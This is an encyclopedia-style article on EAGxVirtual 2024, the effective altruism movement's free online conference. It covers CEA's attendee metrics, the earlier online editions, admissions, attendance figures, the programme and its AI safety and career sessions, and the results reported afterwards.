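# EAGxVirtual 2024: the effective altruism movement's online conference and its reported results

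## EAGx conferences and the online editions before 2024

EAGxVirtual 2024 was a free online conference held from 15 to 17 November 2024 for people interested in effective altruism, including newcomers. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its members disagree about which problems deserve the most effort, and they work on issues as different as lead poisoning, factory farming, pandemics and the safety of artificial intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a nonprofit that supports the movement by holding conferences, running a discussion site called the EA Forum, and helping local groups.

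### EA Global and EAGx

CEA runs the EA Global (EAG) conferences itself. Its staff choose the content, decide on applications and produce the event. EAGx conferences follow the model of TEDx, with the "x" marking an event that community members organise. The Centre for Effective Altruism's guide to the two series puts the division of labour this way: CEA supplies EAGx teams with money and support, including the event app, and the teams handle content, admissions and production. (The app in recent years is Swapcard. Attendees use it to read the agenda, browse each other's profiles and book one-to-ones, which are private meetings between two attendees.)

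EA Global is mostly for people who have a solid grasp of EA's core ideas and already take significant action on them, often as their job. EAGx events are for people who know the core ideas, want to work out what to do with them, and come from or live in the event's region. Neither set of criteria is strict, and CEA tells unsure applicants to apply anyway. Acceptance to one EA Global covers all of that year's EA Globals, but each EAGx team judges its own applicants.

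Unlike most EAGx conferences, an online EAGx has no region. EA Anywhere, an online community group, hosted the 2022 and 2023 editions with support from CEA's events team, so the label "CEA's online conference", which people sometimes use, is only partly accurate. CEA had a larger role in 2020. *Applications are open for EAGxVirtual 2020* (2020) lists it as one of five partners, alongside EA groups in Berlin, Leipzig and Hamburg and the German donation platform effektiv-spenden.org. Who runs the event matters when interpreting its results, because CEA's averages for EA Global describe a more committed group of attendees than an online EAGx admits.

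### How CEA measures its events

CEA surveys attendees after each conference. Its *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* (2024) gives the wording of the main questions.

Likelihood to recommend (LTR) is the average answer, from 0 to 10, to a question that begins "How likely is it that you would recommend EA Global" and asks attendees to think of a like-minded friend or colleague. CEA used to convert these answers into a Net Promoter Score, the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below. It switched to the plain average because, according to *Why CEA has stopped using Net Promoter Score*, the research behind the older score failed to replicate and the score needs larger samples. LTR is a reasonable measure of whether people liked an event but a poor measure of how much they got out of it. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale, with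 in-person EA Globals averaging 9.02 in 2022 and 8.70 in 2023, and newcomers and veterans have different friends in mind when they answer.

CEA measures connections by asking attendees, "How many new connections did you make at this event?" A connection is someone the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as reading a draft blog post. An old acquaintance counts if the attendee would not have felt comfortable asking before the event. This definition is stricter than swapping contact details, but the count gives someone who would do a two-minute favour the same weight as a lifelong collaborator.

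How well connections last is in dispute. Ollie Base, who led CEA's programme for community events, reports in *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023) that he asked attendees again three to eight months later how many connections they had made and got roughly the same answer, which is why he trusts this measure most. A commenter who had been to about five of the conferences replied that, after six months, the number of people he would really ask for a favour had dropped to about zero. Both accounts can be true, because a stable average shows that people's reports are consistent, and nobody checked whether they ever asked for the favours.

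Impactful connections are connections that might speed an attendee along their "path to impact", for example by leading to a job or a collaborator. They are closer to what CEA wants from its events, but attendees have to predict which connections will qualify, usually within days of the meeting, and they apply their own standards. Base had not asked the same people this question again, so it was unknown how stable their answers were.

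For the remaining measure, attendees rate the event against how they would otherwise have spent their time. The scale runs from less than a tenth of the value of the alternative to more than ten times its value. CEA first used the question at EA Global: Boston in 2023. It is the only one of the four measures that accounts for what attendees gave up to attend, and it relies on their guess about how valuable the alternative would have been. The average result at the Bay Area event was slightly better than Boston's, but more people rated the event a worse use of their time than the alternative.

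All four measures depend on who fills in the survey. In the Bay Area, 184 of 820 attendees had completed it when CEA published its review. *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* reports around 1,200 respondents in total from the three EA Globals of 2022, which had roughly 1,300 to 1,500 attendees each. CEA estimates the total number of connections by multiplying the average answer by the number of attendees, which assumes that people who didn't respond made as many connections on average as those who did. This assumption is less plausible for an online event, where a person can register, watch one talk and leave.

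A reader objected that attendees can't know an event's impact so soon, and CEA staff agreed. They reworded the review so that it no longer described the metrics as estimates of impact, and said that follow-up surveys, usually done three months later, measure impact better.

None of this evidence includes a comparison group. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024) compared people who went to EAGxAustralia with people who did not, before the event and six months after, and found no change in behaviour or attitudes that it could attribute to the conference. This null result is weak evidence because the samples were tiny. A commenter calculated that with 38 attendees and 40 others, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size it seemed to observe, and would have needed around 200 people in each group to reach 80%. CEA replied that most of the value probably comes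 from a few people who find a job or a collaborator, which such a study would miss. That is plausible, but CEA's own averages have the same limitation, since a mean of seven connections doesn't show whether any attendee's career changed.

### The first online events, in 2020

Because of COVID-19, CEA replaced its San Francisco conference at short notice with EA Global: Virtual, held on 21–22 March 2020. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported that it had met about half of its goals. The networking app had 456 active users. Average LTR was 7.82, below the in-person scores that CEA had hoped to match. Attendees made 4.4 new connections on average, against 9.6 at EA Global: London in 2019, and the share making five or more fell from 80% to 37%. However, 89% of respondents agreed that they felt welcome.

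EAGxVirtual followed on 13–14 June, with some activity planned for the evening before. The organisers wanted to bring the global community together across all time zones and made one-to-ones the main focus. Attendees chose how much to pay, with a minimum of $5, and needed only slight familiarity with EA, such as having read a few articles or a book. With 1,424 attendees from 57 countries, it was the largest EA conference up to then. Attendees held 2,495 one-to-ones, compared with a target of 700. Each meeting involves two people, so the average attendee had about three and a half.

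LTR rose to 8.44, which CEA described as closer to the usual in-person score. Half of the survey respondents reported a minor change of plan and over a third had changed their mind about something, though a smaller proportion made important connections than at earlier events. CEA also reported 10,456 connections in June, but these were links made inside the networking app. They have nothing to do with favours, so they can't be compared with the 4.4 from March. *Save the dates* (2021) gives a more useful figure for 2020, a survey average of 4.5 new connections per attendee across CEA's online events, which had over 4,000 attendees in total.

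The improvement between March and June is real but hard to explain from the data. In June, the organisers had more time, a format designed for online use, and a different audience, many of whom had no local group and were meeting other EAs for the first time. CEA concluded that online events were normally not quite as good as in-person ones, but were cheaper and easier to attend, and that it would probably keep running them.

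### A hybrid conference in 2021

About 900 people attended EA Global: London in person on 29–31 October 2021, and 630 attended online, according to *The best EA Global yet?*. In CEA's survey of the event, online participants gave a likelihood-to-recommend (LTR) score of 8.1 and made 2.4 connections, compared with 9.1 and 10.2 for in-person participants.

The two groups in this comparison attended largely separate events, so it is weaker evidence than the shared weekend and organiser suggest. According to Barry Grimes's *Join EA Global* (2021), the free online package contained profiles of other virtual attendees, meetings with them, 24 speed-meeting sessions, parties in the virtual venue Gather, and a live stream of the keynotes. In the comments on the post, the organisers explained that they planned to keep the two audiences apart during the weekend and let people opt in to mixing from the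 Monday. Online participants therefore mostly could not book meetings with the people who had travelled to London.

Organisers also had to divide their attention between the in-person and online sides, and CEA admitted that it had not optimised the online one. CEA staff later said that in-person attendees and speakers at a hybrid event are often too busy to meet online attendees. CEA advertised the online places after it had stopped taking applications for the in-person ones, so the two groups probably differed from the start. At a fully online conference, all attendees and speakers take part online, and staff have only one event to run.

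Connections at the fully online events bear this out. The figures below are averages per person, and the last column is a simple division.

| Event | Online | In person | Online as share of in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global: Virtual, March 2020 | 4.4 | 9.6 (London 2019) | 46% |
| EA Global: London, October 2021 (hybrid) | 2.4 | 10.2 | 24% |
| EAGxVirtual, October 2022 | 3.7 | 7.8 (in-person EAGx average) | 47% |

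Online attendees made fewer connections than in-person attendees every time, with nearly half as many at the two fully online events and a quarter as many at the hybrid event in London. Predictions for an online EAGx based on London are therefore likely to be too pessimistic.

### EAGxVirtual in 2022 and 2023

The series returned on 21–23 October 2022. Admission was free, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxVirtual 2022* (2022) invited people familiar with EA's key ideas, including those who had just finished an introductory course or read a book. The organisers had noticed that many newcomers were unsure how to act on what they had learned, and aimed to help them find a next step. Almost 900 people from 75 countries joined, according to *Progress Open Thread* (2022).

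This edition has the best outcome data of the three, thanks to Base's follow-up survey. Besides the 3.7 connections, attendees reported 1.5 impactful ones, compared with 3.3 at in-person EAGx events. Base also scored people's written accounts of what resulted from the event, from 1 point for being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously to 50 for starting a project. EAGxVirtual averaged 0.4 points per attendee and the in-person events averaged 1.1. But EAGxVirtual cost $50 to $80 per person, around a tenth of the in-person figure, and Base called it by far the most cost-effective event his programme ran in that half-year.

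Commenters disputed that conclusion. One pointed out that an event with low enough costs can look cost-effective even if it achieves very little. Another argued that an online weekend takes perhaps half as much of a person's time as an in-person one and yields about half as many connections, so it has no advantage when measured by attendees' time instead of CEA's spending. Which measure is right depends on whether money or attendees' time is scarcer. The comparison is irrelevant for people who could not have travelled to an in-person conference.

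EAGxVirtual 2023, held on 17–19 November, again aimed to help people find their next step. Its organisers wanted material useful outside Western countries. They dropped the requirement of previous engagement with EA, set no cap on numbers and, in *Apply Now* (2023), said they intended to approve most applications. Friday had introductory sessions and a career fair, and "ambassadors" for different fields offered advice through the weekend. One team member had found a mentor at the 2020 edition and worked with them for six months, the kind of rare, large result CEA hopes for.

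The announced speakers included the philosopher Peter Singer, Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute, and Neel Nanda, who was working at DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The organisers announced this line-up without stating the year, but they gave the opening date as Friday 17 November, which fits 2023, since 17 November 2024 was a Sunday.

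*Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), written by the organisers of that year's conference, reports that 1,400 people registered for the 2023 edition. Sasha Berezhnoi (2023), the event lead, wrote in *Progress Open Thread* on the final day that more than 1,300 had joined. The figures are compatible, but together they would mean that over 90% of registrants turned up, which is a lot for a free online event. Base's cost estimates for 2022 suggest a lower rate. The cost per person was $50 counting everyone who registered and $80 counting only those online for at least a few hours, so only about 60% of registrants stayed that long. "Joined" in 2023 probably means something looser, perhaps opening the app. The organisers also used "joined" for the "almost 900" people in 2022, so the two figures can still be compared, and by that measure the conference grew by somewhat under half in a year. It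 was still a little smaller than the June 2020 edition.

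## Organisers, admissions and attendees in 2024

On 5 August 2024, in *Apply to help run EAGxSingapore or EAGxVirtual!*, Dion and Malone (2024) called for people to organise a conference in Singapore in December and one online in November. CEA expected the online event to draw 1,500 or more people, up from over 1,400 in 2023. It wanted to reach community members and EA organisations all over the world, and hoped especially to help people who had not been able to attend in person or who had no EA group nearby.

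### The organising team

Would-be organisers had until 26 August to apply. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) planned to make offers in the week of 9 September for jobs starting around the end of the month, about seven weeks before the conference opened. According to CEA's *EAGxVirtual 2024 Conference Organiser Role* (2024), the core team would be four or five part-time contractors working remotely. Pay was hourly and depended partly on where the person lived.

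The team lead could expect an estimated 400 to 650 hours of work, the production and content leads about 250 each, the mentorship lead 200, the communications lead 150 and the volunteer coordinator 100. These estimates total 1,350 to 1,600 paid hours, or about one per expected attendee, not counting the work of the 20 to 40 volunteers. The real total may have been lower, because the estimates assume several months of light work before a busy final month, and a late-September start didn't leave time for that.

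EAGx teams typically have someone in charge of admissions. For the online event, CEA wrote job descriptions for mentorship and communications leads but not for an admissions lead, although the team lead's description mentions hiring one. CEA probably made this choice because the organisers meant to accept most applicants, so choosing between them would take little work and persuading people to apply would take more.

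CEA also kept more control than the comparison with TEDx suggests. The content lead was to get final sign-off from CEA representatives on programming decisions, and the team lead was to make strategic decisions "following guidance from CEA and other stakeholders". These plans for the jobs don't show how often CEA overruled anyone.

AllisonA, Dion Tan, Sasha Berezhnoi, Nguyên and Sarah Bluhm signed the team's November posts. At least two of them, Tan and Berezhnoi, had worked on the 2023 edition. CEA hired Tan as an EAGx Coordinator in 2024, after work on that edition and on EAGx events in the Philippines and Singapore, according to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*. Berezhnoi, a co-founder of EA Russia, was the event lead in 2023. *Curious about EAGxVirtual* (Sasha, Dion and Ollie, 2023), in which the two answered questions about that year's event with CEA's Ollie Base,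 gave their affiliation as "EAGxVirtual / EA Anywhere".

Bluhm ran the EA group at Aalto in Finland during her master's degree and has organised EAGx conferences, according to *Sarah Bluhm*, a Centre for Effective Altruism staff profile from her later job supporting university groups. AllisonA published the call for attendees on 7 October. The posts don't give full names for AllisonA or Nguyên, or state who held which job in 2024.

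### Admissions

Attendance was free but required an application and registration. The event's official page, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), describes an application form that took 5 to 15 minutes and asked for basic details, applicants' engagement with EA and whether they would volunteer. Successful applicants then had to register through an emailed link, which took about five more minutes.

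The organisers did not require previous engagement with EA or background knowledge of it, and they announced in October that they intended to approve most applications. The policy was the same as in 2023 and looser than usual for EAGx. Applicants still had to describe their engagement, and the organisers asked them to answer thoughtfully, partly because the answers would help the team schedule relevant sessions. The general rules on the event page set a minimum age of 18 for every EA Global and EAGx conference, which CEA attributes to its insurance policy.

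AllisonA, Dion and colleagues (2024), in *Updates for EAGxVirtual 2024*, assured readers that an accepted application would not take anyone else's place. A physical venue has limited capacity, and CEA's net cost for in-person EAGx events averaged about $580 per attendee in 2024. An online conference can grow much more cheaply, though extra attendees still take up the time of the people they ask for one-to-ones. Applications stayed open until 23:59 UTC on 14 November, the night before the conference began.

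The main reason for such an open policy was geography. In October, the organisers argued that people who live far from the major EA centres, or who can't travel easily, often have fewer connections and opportunities, so a conversation with someone better connected may make more difference to them. In *Save The Date*, CEA's announcement of the 2025 successor, Solar and Sargent (2025) gave a fuller list of obstacles: no conference nearby, travel costs and visa restrictions.

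Going online removes all three but requires a decent internet connection. Before the 2023 edition, several groups were planning to attend together from one room. Berezhnoi thought this especially valuable where home internet is unreliable but people can book a room with a fibre connection at a university or coworking space. The 2024 team encouraged local groups to hold watch parties.

On the opening day, AllisonA, Berezhnoi and colleagues (2024) reported in their post *EAGxVirtual 2024* that they had received emails from people unsure whether to attend. Some couldn't commit to the whole weekend or confirm their schedule in advance. Others felt unqualified, didn't want to take someone else's place, were unsure how old or experienced the other attendees would be, or had been disappointed by earlier online events.

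CEA hears something similar about EA Global, where people in its core audience hold back because they fear they won't gain enough to justify the cost of their attendance. That worry has some basis at a conference costing well over a thousand dollars a head, but much less at a free online one. Nine days before the opening, the organisers had already told readers that nobody needed to be available all weekend and that anyone unsure "should probably just apply". People still expressed these doubts, which suggests that a lenient admissions policy does little for those who doubt they belong, perhaps because they never read it or don't believe it applies to them. The team responded by streaming the talks publicly, so that people could watch without registering.

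Some people had been disappointed by earlier online events, a reasonable objection that easier admission doesn't address. The organisers didn't publish how many people raised each doubt, and they could only guess how many others had the same doubts but never wrote to them.

### Applications, registrations and attendance

The public figures count different things, and several are forecasts.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
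|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | 1,500 or more | Attendees CEA expected |
| 7 October 2024 | 1,000+ | Attendees the organisers thought likely, with a hope of beating the 1,400 registrations of 2023 |
| 6 November 2024 | 900+, from 75+ countries | Applications received |
| 6 November 2024 | Over 1,000 | People the organisers expected to join |
| 15 November 2024 | 86 | Countries represented at the opening |
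| 15 November 2024 | 27 | People who were the only registrant from their country |
| 15 November 2024 | 1,000+ | Attendees available for networking in Swapcard |
| 27 August 2025 | 1,000+, from 75+ countries | "Participants", as CEA described them afterwards |

Expectations fell as the conference approached. The early November forecast relied on a late rush of applications, which the organisers said was traditional in the last two weeks. To match the 1,400 registrations of 2023, they would have needed up to 500 more applications in the remaining eight days, even if every applicant was accepted and registered.

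The country figures are more precise. People from 75 countries joined the 2022 edition, so the 2024 figure of 86 is probably a real increase in reach, though it seems to count people who registered rather than people who joined. Giving a location also seems to have been optional, because a map in the early November update covered only "registrants that provided their location". If the later count also left out people who gave no location, the true number of countries could be higher.

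Of the 86 countries, 27, or almost a third, had only one registrant. The organisers said the conference might be one of these people's best chances to engage with EA ideas and the community. That seems right, and it is a good argument for holding the event online. But 27 people are at most 3% of an event with over 1,000 attendees, and nobody has reported how many of them attended or whom they met.

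None of these sources gives an exact attendance. CEA counted about 3,000 people at EAGx conferences and EA Summits (smaller events that local groups run) in 2024, but included only those who attended in person. If the online event had 1,000 attendees, it was a third as large as those events combined. That comparison overstates participation in the online event, because someone who flew to a conference for the weekend almost certainly took part in more of it than someone who opened an app. Base estimated how many registrants stayed for at least a few hours in 2022, but there is no public equivalent for 2024.

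Comparing attendance with 2023 is also difficult. Dion and Malone's "over 1400 attendees" for 2023 probably refers to registrations, since Berezhnoi gave a lower figure for the people who joined. The only figure for 2024 is "1,000+", which could mean 1,010 people or 1,450.

The 2024 edition was probably smaller than the previous year's. On the opening day, the organisers announced a record number of sessions, and they would have had good reason to mention it if registrations had also risen. They posted this less than four hours after applications closed, so they may not have had a final count, but Solar and Sargent were still using the same round number nine months later. Solar and Sargent also wrote "75+ countries", the phrase from the publicity before the event, although the organisers had since counted 86. They may have copied both figures from old announcements, in which case neither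 is independent evidence of who attended.

### Newcomers and experienced attendees

On 6 November the organisers wrote that people often associate EAGx with a younger or newer audience, but that this edition had drawn a higher number of people in the middle of their careers who had already spent several years involved in EA. On 15 November they wrote that many attendees were newcomers, and that this was a reason for designing sessions to help people get started.

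Both statements can be true, because the number of experienced people can rise while newcomers remain the majority. The organisers didn't say what the number was higher than, but they probably meant the previous year's. They published no percentage for either group, so "many" could mean a quarter of the attendees or three-quarters. They had the data to calculate one, because the application form asked everyone about their engagement with EA.

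Someone can also be well into a career and still be new to EA. At the 2023 conference, Base met a person who had taught English in China for a decade and was finding out how to contribute. Base considered that experience valuable for a range of EA causes. Meetups for mid- and late-career professionals were among the most popular that year, so this group was not new to the conference in 2024. People who live far from any venue can follow EA for years before attending a conference, so Berezhnoi's remark that the 2023 event was many attendees' first EA conference is no substitute for the missing percentage of newcomers.

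To encourage experienced people to attend, the organisers said that highly engaged attendees at previous editions had valued the new connections and the perspectives from around the world. A 2023 comment by Joseph Lemien supports this. He described a conversation with someone from the animal charity Mercy for Animals about food systems in Southeast Asia, including the logistics of transporting vegetables, and thought he might have learned more from it than from any other conversation at an EA Global or EAGx event. Lemien was replying to a request for good experiences, so his comment doesn't show how common such conversations are.

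The other reason for experienced people to attend was to help others. The organisers asked them to be available for conversations and feedback, arguing that this could change the course of someone's life in a place with few other contacts. The organisers also ran a mentorship programme, which they called "more robust than before", and particularly welcomed applications from underrepresented groups and people of all ages. The mentorship lead's job included deciding on every participant in the programme, so a person could get into the conference easily and still not get a mentor. This selection makes sense because mentors' time is more limited than places at an online conference.

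Attendees who were willing to help in these conversations could not always do so. Taymon, a software engineer who attended in 2024, wrote on the last day that several people had invited him to one-to-ones to ask for career advice. Most wanted to know how to get hired, but he hadn't looked for a job in more than eight years. He couldn't find a better place to send them, and thought a group for EA software engineers had existed but become inactive.

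Berezhnoi confirmed that the group was inactive and pointed him to its old recordings and to a data science group. Another commenter, Eevee, said that several overlapping groups for technology workers had merged over the years and eventually become a channel in EA Anywhere's online chat. Eevee suspected that a lack of leadership had contributed to the decline, and added that other communities, including the AI safety community, already served software engineers well.

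This is one person's experience, but the problem is probably common at a conference with open admissions. Newcomers identify experienced people by their job titles, but doing a job well for years doesn't teach someone how to get hired for it now.

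## The programme of 15–17 November and its AI safety content

The people who wanted Taymon's advice had asked for it in one-to-ones, which EA conferences usually encourage attendees to prioritise. On the opening day, AllisonA and colleagues on the organising team wrote that they were "less certain" one-to-ones were the best focus for an online event. They had designed sessions to help the many newcomers start engaging with EA ideas and meet the EA community in their own region.

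### One-to-ones or sessions

In June 2020, the organisers of the online conference had made one-to-ones its main focus. There are good reasons to doubt that this works for newcomers. To get much out of a one-to-one, an attendee has to pick a suitable person from over 1,000 profiles and bring a question they can answer, and someone who has only just heard of EA may struggle with both. Attendees also had little time to prepare, because this conference took applications until the night before, whereas CEA's conferences normally open Swapcard a week or two in advance. Talks and group meetups are easier for people who arrive unprepared.

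In the comments on the opening-day post, Berezhnoi disagreed with the usual argument that people should spend the weekend on one-to-ones because they can watch recorded talks at any time. Berezhnoi had found that most people, Berezhnoi included, only watch talks if they attend them live. This is an impression and not viewing data, but if it is right, most people who are told to skip the talks will never see them. Berezhnoi also noted that an online event can invite speakers from anywhere, including people who couldn't present at an in-person EAGx. Moving a conference online may therefore harm talks less than meetings, since attendees of the 2022 online edition made about half as many connections as attendees of in-person EAGx events.

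On the other hand, the rare large results that CEA hopes for often start with a conversation, as with the team member who found a mentor at the 2020 edition. CEA also counts connections in its surveys, so a conference that moved people from one-to-ones into talks could score worse even if newcomers learned more. The 2024 team still encouraged registered attendees to book one-to-ones.

The new emphasis also involved fewer talks than the phrase "100+ content sessions" suggests. The organisers called that number a record and advertised more than 30 hours of talks, 20 office hours (drop-in sessions with a speaker or an organisation's staff) and 25 meetups, plus workshops. Talks typically lasted an hour, so there were probably about 30. If the organisers counted everything on the agenda as content, talks made up about a third of the sessions, and attendees could take part in most of the others.

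### Schedule and platforms

Friday had introductory sessions and the organisation fair, where attendees could meet staff from organisations working on EA causes. AllisonA and colleagues said the fair had been the best-attended event of the 2023 edition. The 2024 fair ran from 16:30 to 18:00 UTC in Gather Town, a virtual venue where people move characters around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. The organisers also intended Gather Town for unplanned conversations. Most meetups, for people with a shared cause or background, used Gatheround, a video platform that the team chose for small-group conversations with prompts. Anyone who wanted to try everything needed three platforms, including Swapcard, and the organisers promised a guide for people who were uncomfortable with them.

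The October announcement, *Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024*, promised sessions in "global time zones". According to the organisers' November plan, Saturday's programme would run for 17 hours, from 09:00 UTC to 02:00 on Sunday. The programme would resume at 07:00 and include a 19:00 session of lightning talks, very short talks pitched by attendees.

These hours suited Europe and Africa best. In Singapore and Manila, Saturday's sessions began at 17:00, the five-hour break lasted from 10:00 to 15:00 on Sunday, and the organisation fair began at half past midnight. People who couldn't attend the fair could still meet many of the organisations in office hours or one-to-ones over the weekend, but they had to know which ones they wanted to meet, which a fair helps people find out. Any long break falls in the daytime somewhere, so a small team could not have chosen hours that suited everyone.

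The mentorship programme spared newcomers the difficulty of choosing whom to ask by connecting accepted mentees with experienced community members. If the matches are good, this seems a better use of an experienced person's time than a series of requests from strangers. The organisers didn't publish how many pairs there were or explain what made the programme "more robust" than its predecessor.

Local watch parties let people watch with others without having to arrange meetings. EA Barcelona's *EAGxVirtual Conference* (2024) invited people to watch some of Saturday's talks together, discuss them in groups and have a free vegan lunch. Its sign-up page showed eight people going. Signing up did not register anyone for the conference, so the conference's figures may leave out some people who watched this way. The group recommended that anyone who wanted to meet people elsewhere also register,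 and offered to help first-timers.

### AI safety and the other subjects

AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, was clearly part of the programme. Its share is harder to establish because the organisers gave no breakdown by subject in their posts. AllisonA and colleagues named five talks in their preview. In the comments on the opening-day post, Berezhnoi picked out five sessions and AllisonA listed eight related to careers. Together, they named 16 different sessions, which the table groups by main subject.

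| Main subject | Sessions | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Careers in general | 6 | Planning how to have an impact, routes into careers, mentoring, and three workshops on finding or changing roles |
| Ideas and research across causes | 4 | Worldview uncertainty, existential hope, models of EA, and the data site Our World in Data |
| AI | 2 | Regulation, and opportunities for Southeast Asians (also covering biosecurity) |
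| Animals | 2 | The future of nonhuman animals, and careers helping animals in low- and middle-income countries |
| Biosecurity | 1 | An introduction to the field |
| Global health | 1 | Working with governments to eliminate lead exposure |

Careers come first partly because AllisonA's list consisted entirely of career sessions. The other two lists contain nine different sessions, two of them about AI. Nothing in the three lists suggests that AI was the main emphasis. But the organisers chose these sessions to attract a broad audience, and they make up at most 16% of the programme, so AI's share of the full programme could be quite different.

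Subject tags in Swapcard would not settle the question either, because the session most plainly about AI policy, *Sebastian Lodemann Memorial Lectures on Regulating General Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS)* (2024), has no subject tag on its page. General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many different kinds of task. Three experts shared an hour on Saturday evening, European time. Claire Boine gave an overview of the regulations, Céline Castets-Renard discussed the code of practice that the EU was preparing for general-purpose AI, and Richard Mallah discussed an element he considered missing from regulation. Each had about 20 minutes, which was enough to introduce the subject but not to work through the details of a legal text.

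Li-Lian Ang's talk on Friday was about how to enter the field. Ang was a product manager at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and other subjects. According to *Opportunities for Southeast Asians in AI safety and biosecurity* (2024), she would present the opportunities and projects of people in BlueDot's community, particularly those with a Southeast Asian background, so that listeners could follow their example. Biosecurity is work to prevent or prepare for pandemics and other biological threats.

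This talk is the clearest example of the regional contact that the organisers wanted. It began at 20:00 in Jakarta and Bangkok and 21:00 in Singapore and Manila, and ended with questions. Examples from their own region are useful to people who have only heard of AI safety jobs in San Francisco or London, but they come from those who managed to enter the field, so they reveal little about the chances of doing so. Anyone in Singapore who wanted to meet employers at the organisation fair after the talk had to wait two and a half hours, until after midnight.

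Judging by their descriptions, neither session was about technical research on making AI systems safe. That suits an audience with many newcomers, though there may have been technical sessions elsewhere on the agenda. The 2023 meetups suggest some demand for the topic. The organisers listed AI safety first among that year's five most popular meetups, followed by global health and development, farmed animal welfare, mental health, and mid- and late-career professionals. They gave no attendance figures, so the order may not reflect attendance.

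Two talks on related subjects show why it is hard to separate AI safety content from the rest of the programme. *The Role of Existential Hope in Shaping Our Future* (2024) describes a talk by Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute, who argued for aiming at very good futures as well as trying to avoid catastrophes. Its tags were existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a priority. Many people come to AI safety through these ideas, but a talk about them isn't necessarily about AI. In *What is Biosecurity and how do I get involved?* (2024), which started at 23:00 UTC on Saturday, the speaker, Sofya, briefly introduced her field and described her own career, including its difficulties.

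*On-ramps* (2024), another careers talk, compared careers by their impact per person and by their "absorbency", meaning how many people they can effectively take in each year. Both matter when advising a large audience, because a path with ten openings a year may be excellent for the ten people who get them and still be bad advice for a thousand attendees. The talk covered policy, research, and founding companies or charities, with a focus on programmes that help people take the last step into such work. The speaker had already given it at EA Global: London that year.

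Taymon's comment suggests a gap in this career advice. He distinguished between how to get hired and which career best fits EA's priorities, and said that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, specialises in the second question. Most of the career sessions that AllisonA listed also seem to be about choosing a path, although the conference page had promised help with "application skills" and the workshop on career transitions may have covered them. Taymon was only one attendee, but if other experienced people received similar requests, a session on job applications would have been more useful to newcomers than another talk about causes.

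The other detailed comment, by Eevee, summarised Hayley Clatterbuck's talk on worldview uncertainty. Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, discussed how altruists with conflicting values could bargain through loans, wagers and trades. Eevee suggested that the EA community already had something similar in its Donation Election, in which people vote on which charities should receive money.

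Eevee imagined two donors, Alice and Bob. Alice prefers a charity that gives people cash, Bob prefers one that provides lawyers for chickens, and both have the same pandemic charity as their second choice. Bob worries that Alice's donation will cancel out the good his own does for animals, so he proposes that they both give to the pandemic charity. Ranked-choice voting can produce the same result even if they never meet. If Alice's and Bob's favourite charities get few votes, those charities are eliminated and both votes transfer to the pandemic charity.

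The example works only because both favourites are unpopular. If Alice's favourite does well enough to stay in the count, her vote stays with it while Bob's vote moves on, and he gets nothing in return. In a trade, each side gives something up on condition that the other does too, and voting has no such condition. Still, Eevee took an idea from a talk and applied it to an existing institution the same weekend, without needing a one-to-one meeting.

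### The public livestream

The organisers called the public stream of the talks a trial and gave accessibility and transparency as their reasons. Berezhnoi described it as a milestone in an effort, begun in 2022, to make the conference more accessible.

People who only watched the stream missed most of the ways to meet others, because only registered attendees could join meetups, workshops and office hours or book one-to-ones in Swapcard. Recordings of the streamed talks also appeared in Swapcard as soon as each session ended. People who couldn't commit to a weekend or felt unqualified to attend could watch the stream without applying. It was much less useful to people with no EA contacts nearby, whose main reason to attend an online conference is to meet others in EA.

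The timing also limited what the trial could achieve. The team announced the stream a few hours after applications closed, so a hesitant viewer who liked the talks could only sign up to hear about the next conference. Streaming Friday's introductory sessions while applications were still open would have tested whether talks persuade hesitant viewers to join. The organisers asked for feedback on the decision to stream, but the only commenters on the post from outside the team, Taymon and Eevee, didn't mention it.

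## Reported results and the move to EA Connect in 2025

CEA's attendee survey probably gathered much more feedback on EAGxVirtual 2024 than Taymon and Eevee gave in their public comments, but neither CEA nor the organisers appear to have published that feedback. In mid-January 2025, the EA Forum's *EAGx* topic page listed the team's call for applications, November update and livestream thread, but no retrospective. CEA mentioned the event only in passing in its later posts.

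Some other EAGx teams did publish results for 2024. *EAGxLATAM 2024 retrospective* reports over 1,500 connections among 253 attendees in Mexico City, at a cost of $83 per connection. Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues counted 371 applications, 278 registrations and 259 people who collected a badge in *EAGxAustralasia 2024 public report*. Separate counts like these would be even more useful for a free online event, because people lose nothing if they register and don't attend.

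### CEA's later statements about the event

The most precise attendance figure comes from *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, February 2026), which reports 1,230 unique attendees at virtual events in 2024. The post doesn't name the events, but EAGxVirtual probably accounts for all or nearly all of the total. If so, the conference was slightly smaller than in 2023, when more than 1,300 people joined. The post also doesn't define an attendee, so the figure could include people who opened the app and left.

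In August 2025, while advertising the next conference, Solar and Sargent credited the event with "hundreds of new connections and collaborations". They cited no survey, and the phrase is probably a loose claim rather than a measurement. Taken literally, it would mean less than one connection per person among the 1,230 attendees. Attendees of the 2022 online edition averaged 3.7 connections, a rate that would have produced about 4,500 in 2024, and the conference is unlikely to have become that much worse in two years.

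The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Connect 2025* (2025) says that the organisation fair was the most-attended event at EAGxVirtual 2024. The 2024 team had written the same thing about the 2023 fair, and the 2025 page also uses that team's phrase "more robust than before" to describe its mentorship programme. The attendance claim may be true, but CEA may have reused the old text without checking whether the fair had come first again.

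### The EAGx averages for 2024

*Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* (Base and Labenz, 2024), published on 20 December, about a month after the online conference, gave scores for EAGx events as a group. Attendees' likelihood to recommend the events averaged 8.9 out of 10. They typically made about 9 new connections and rated the events as five to six times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with their time.

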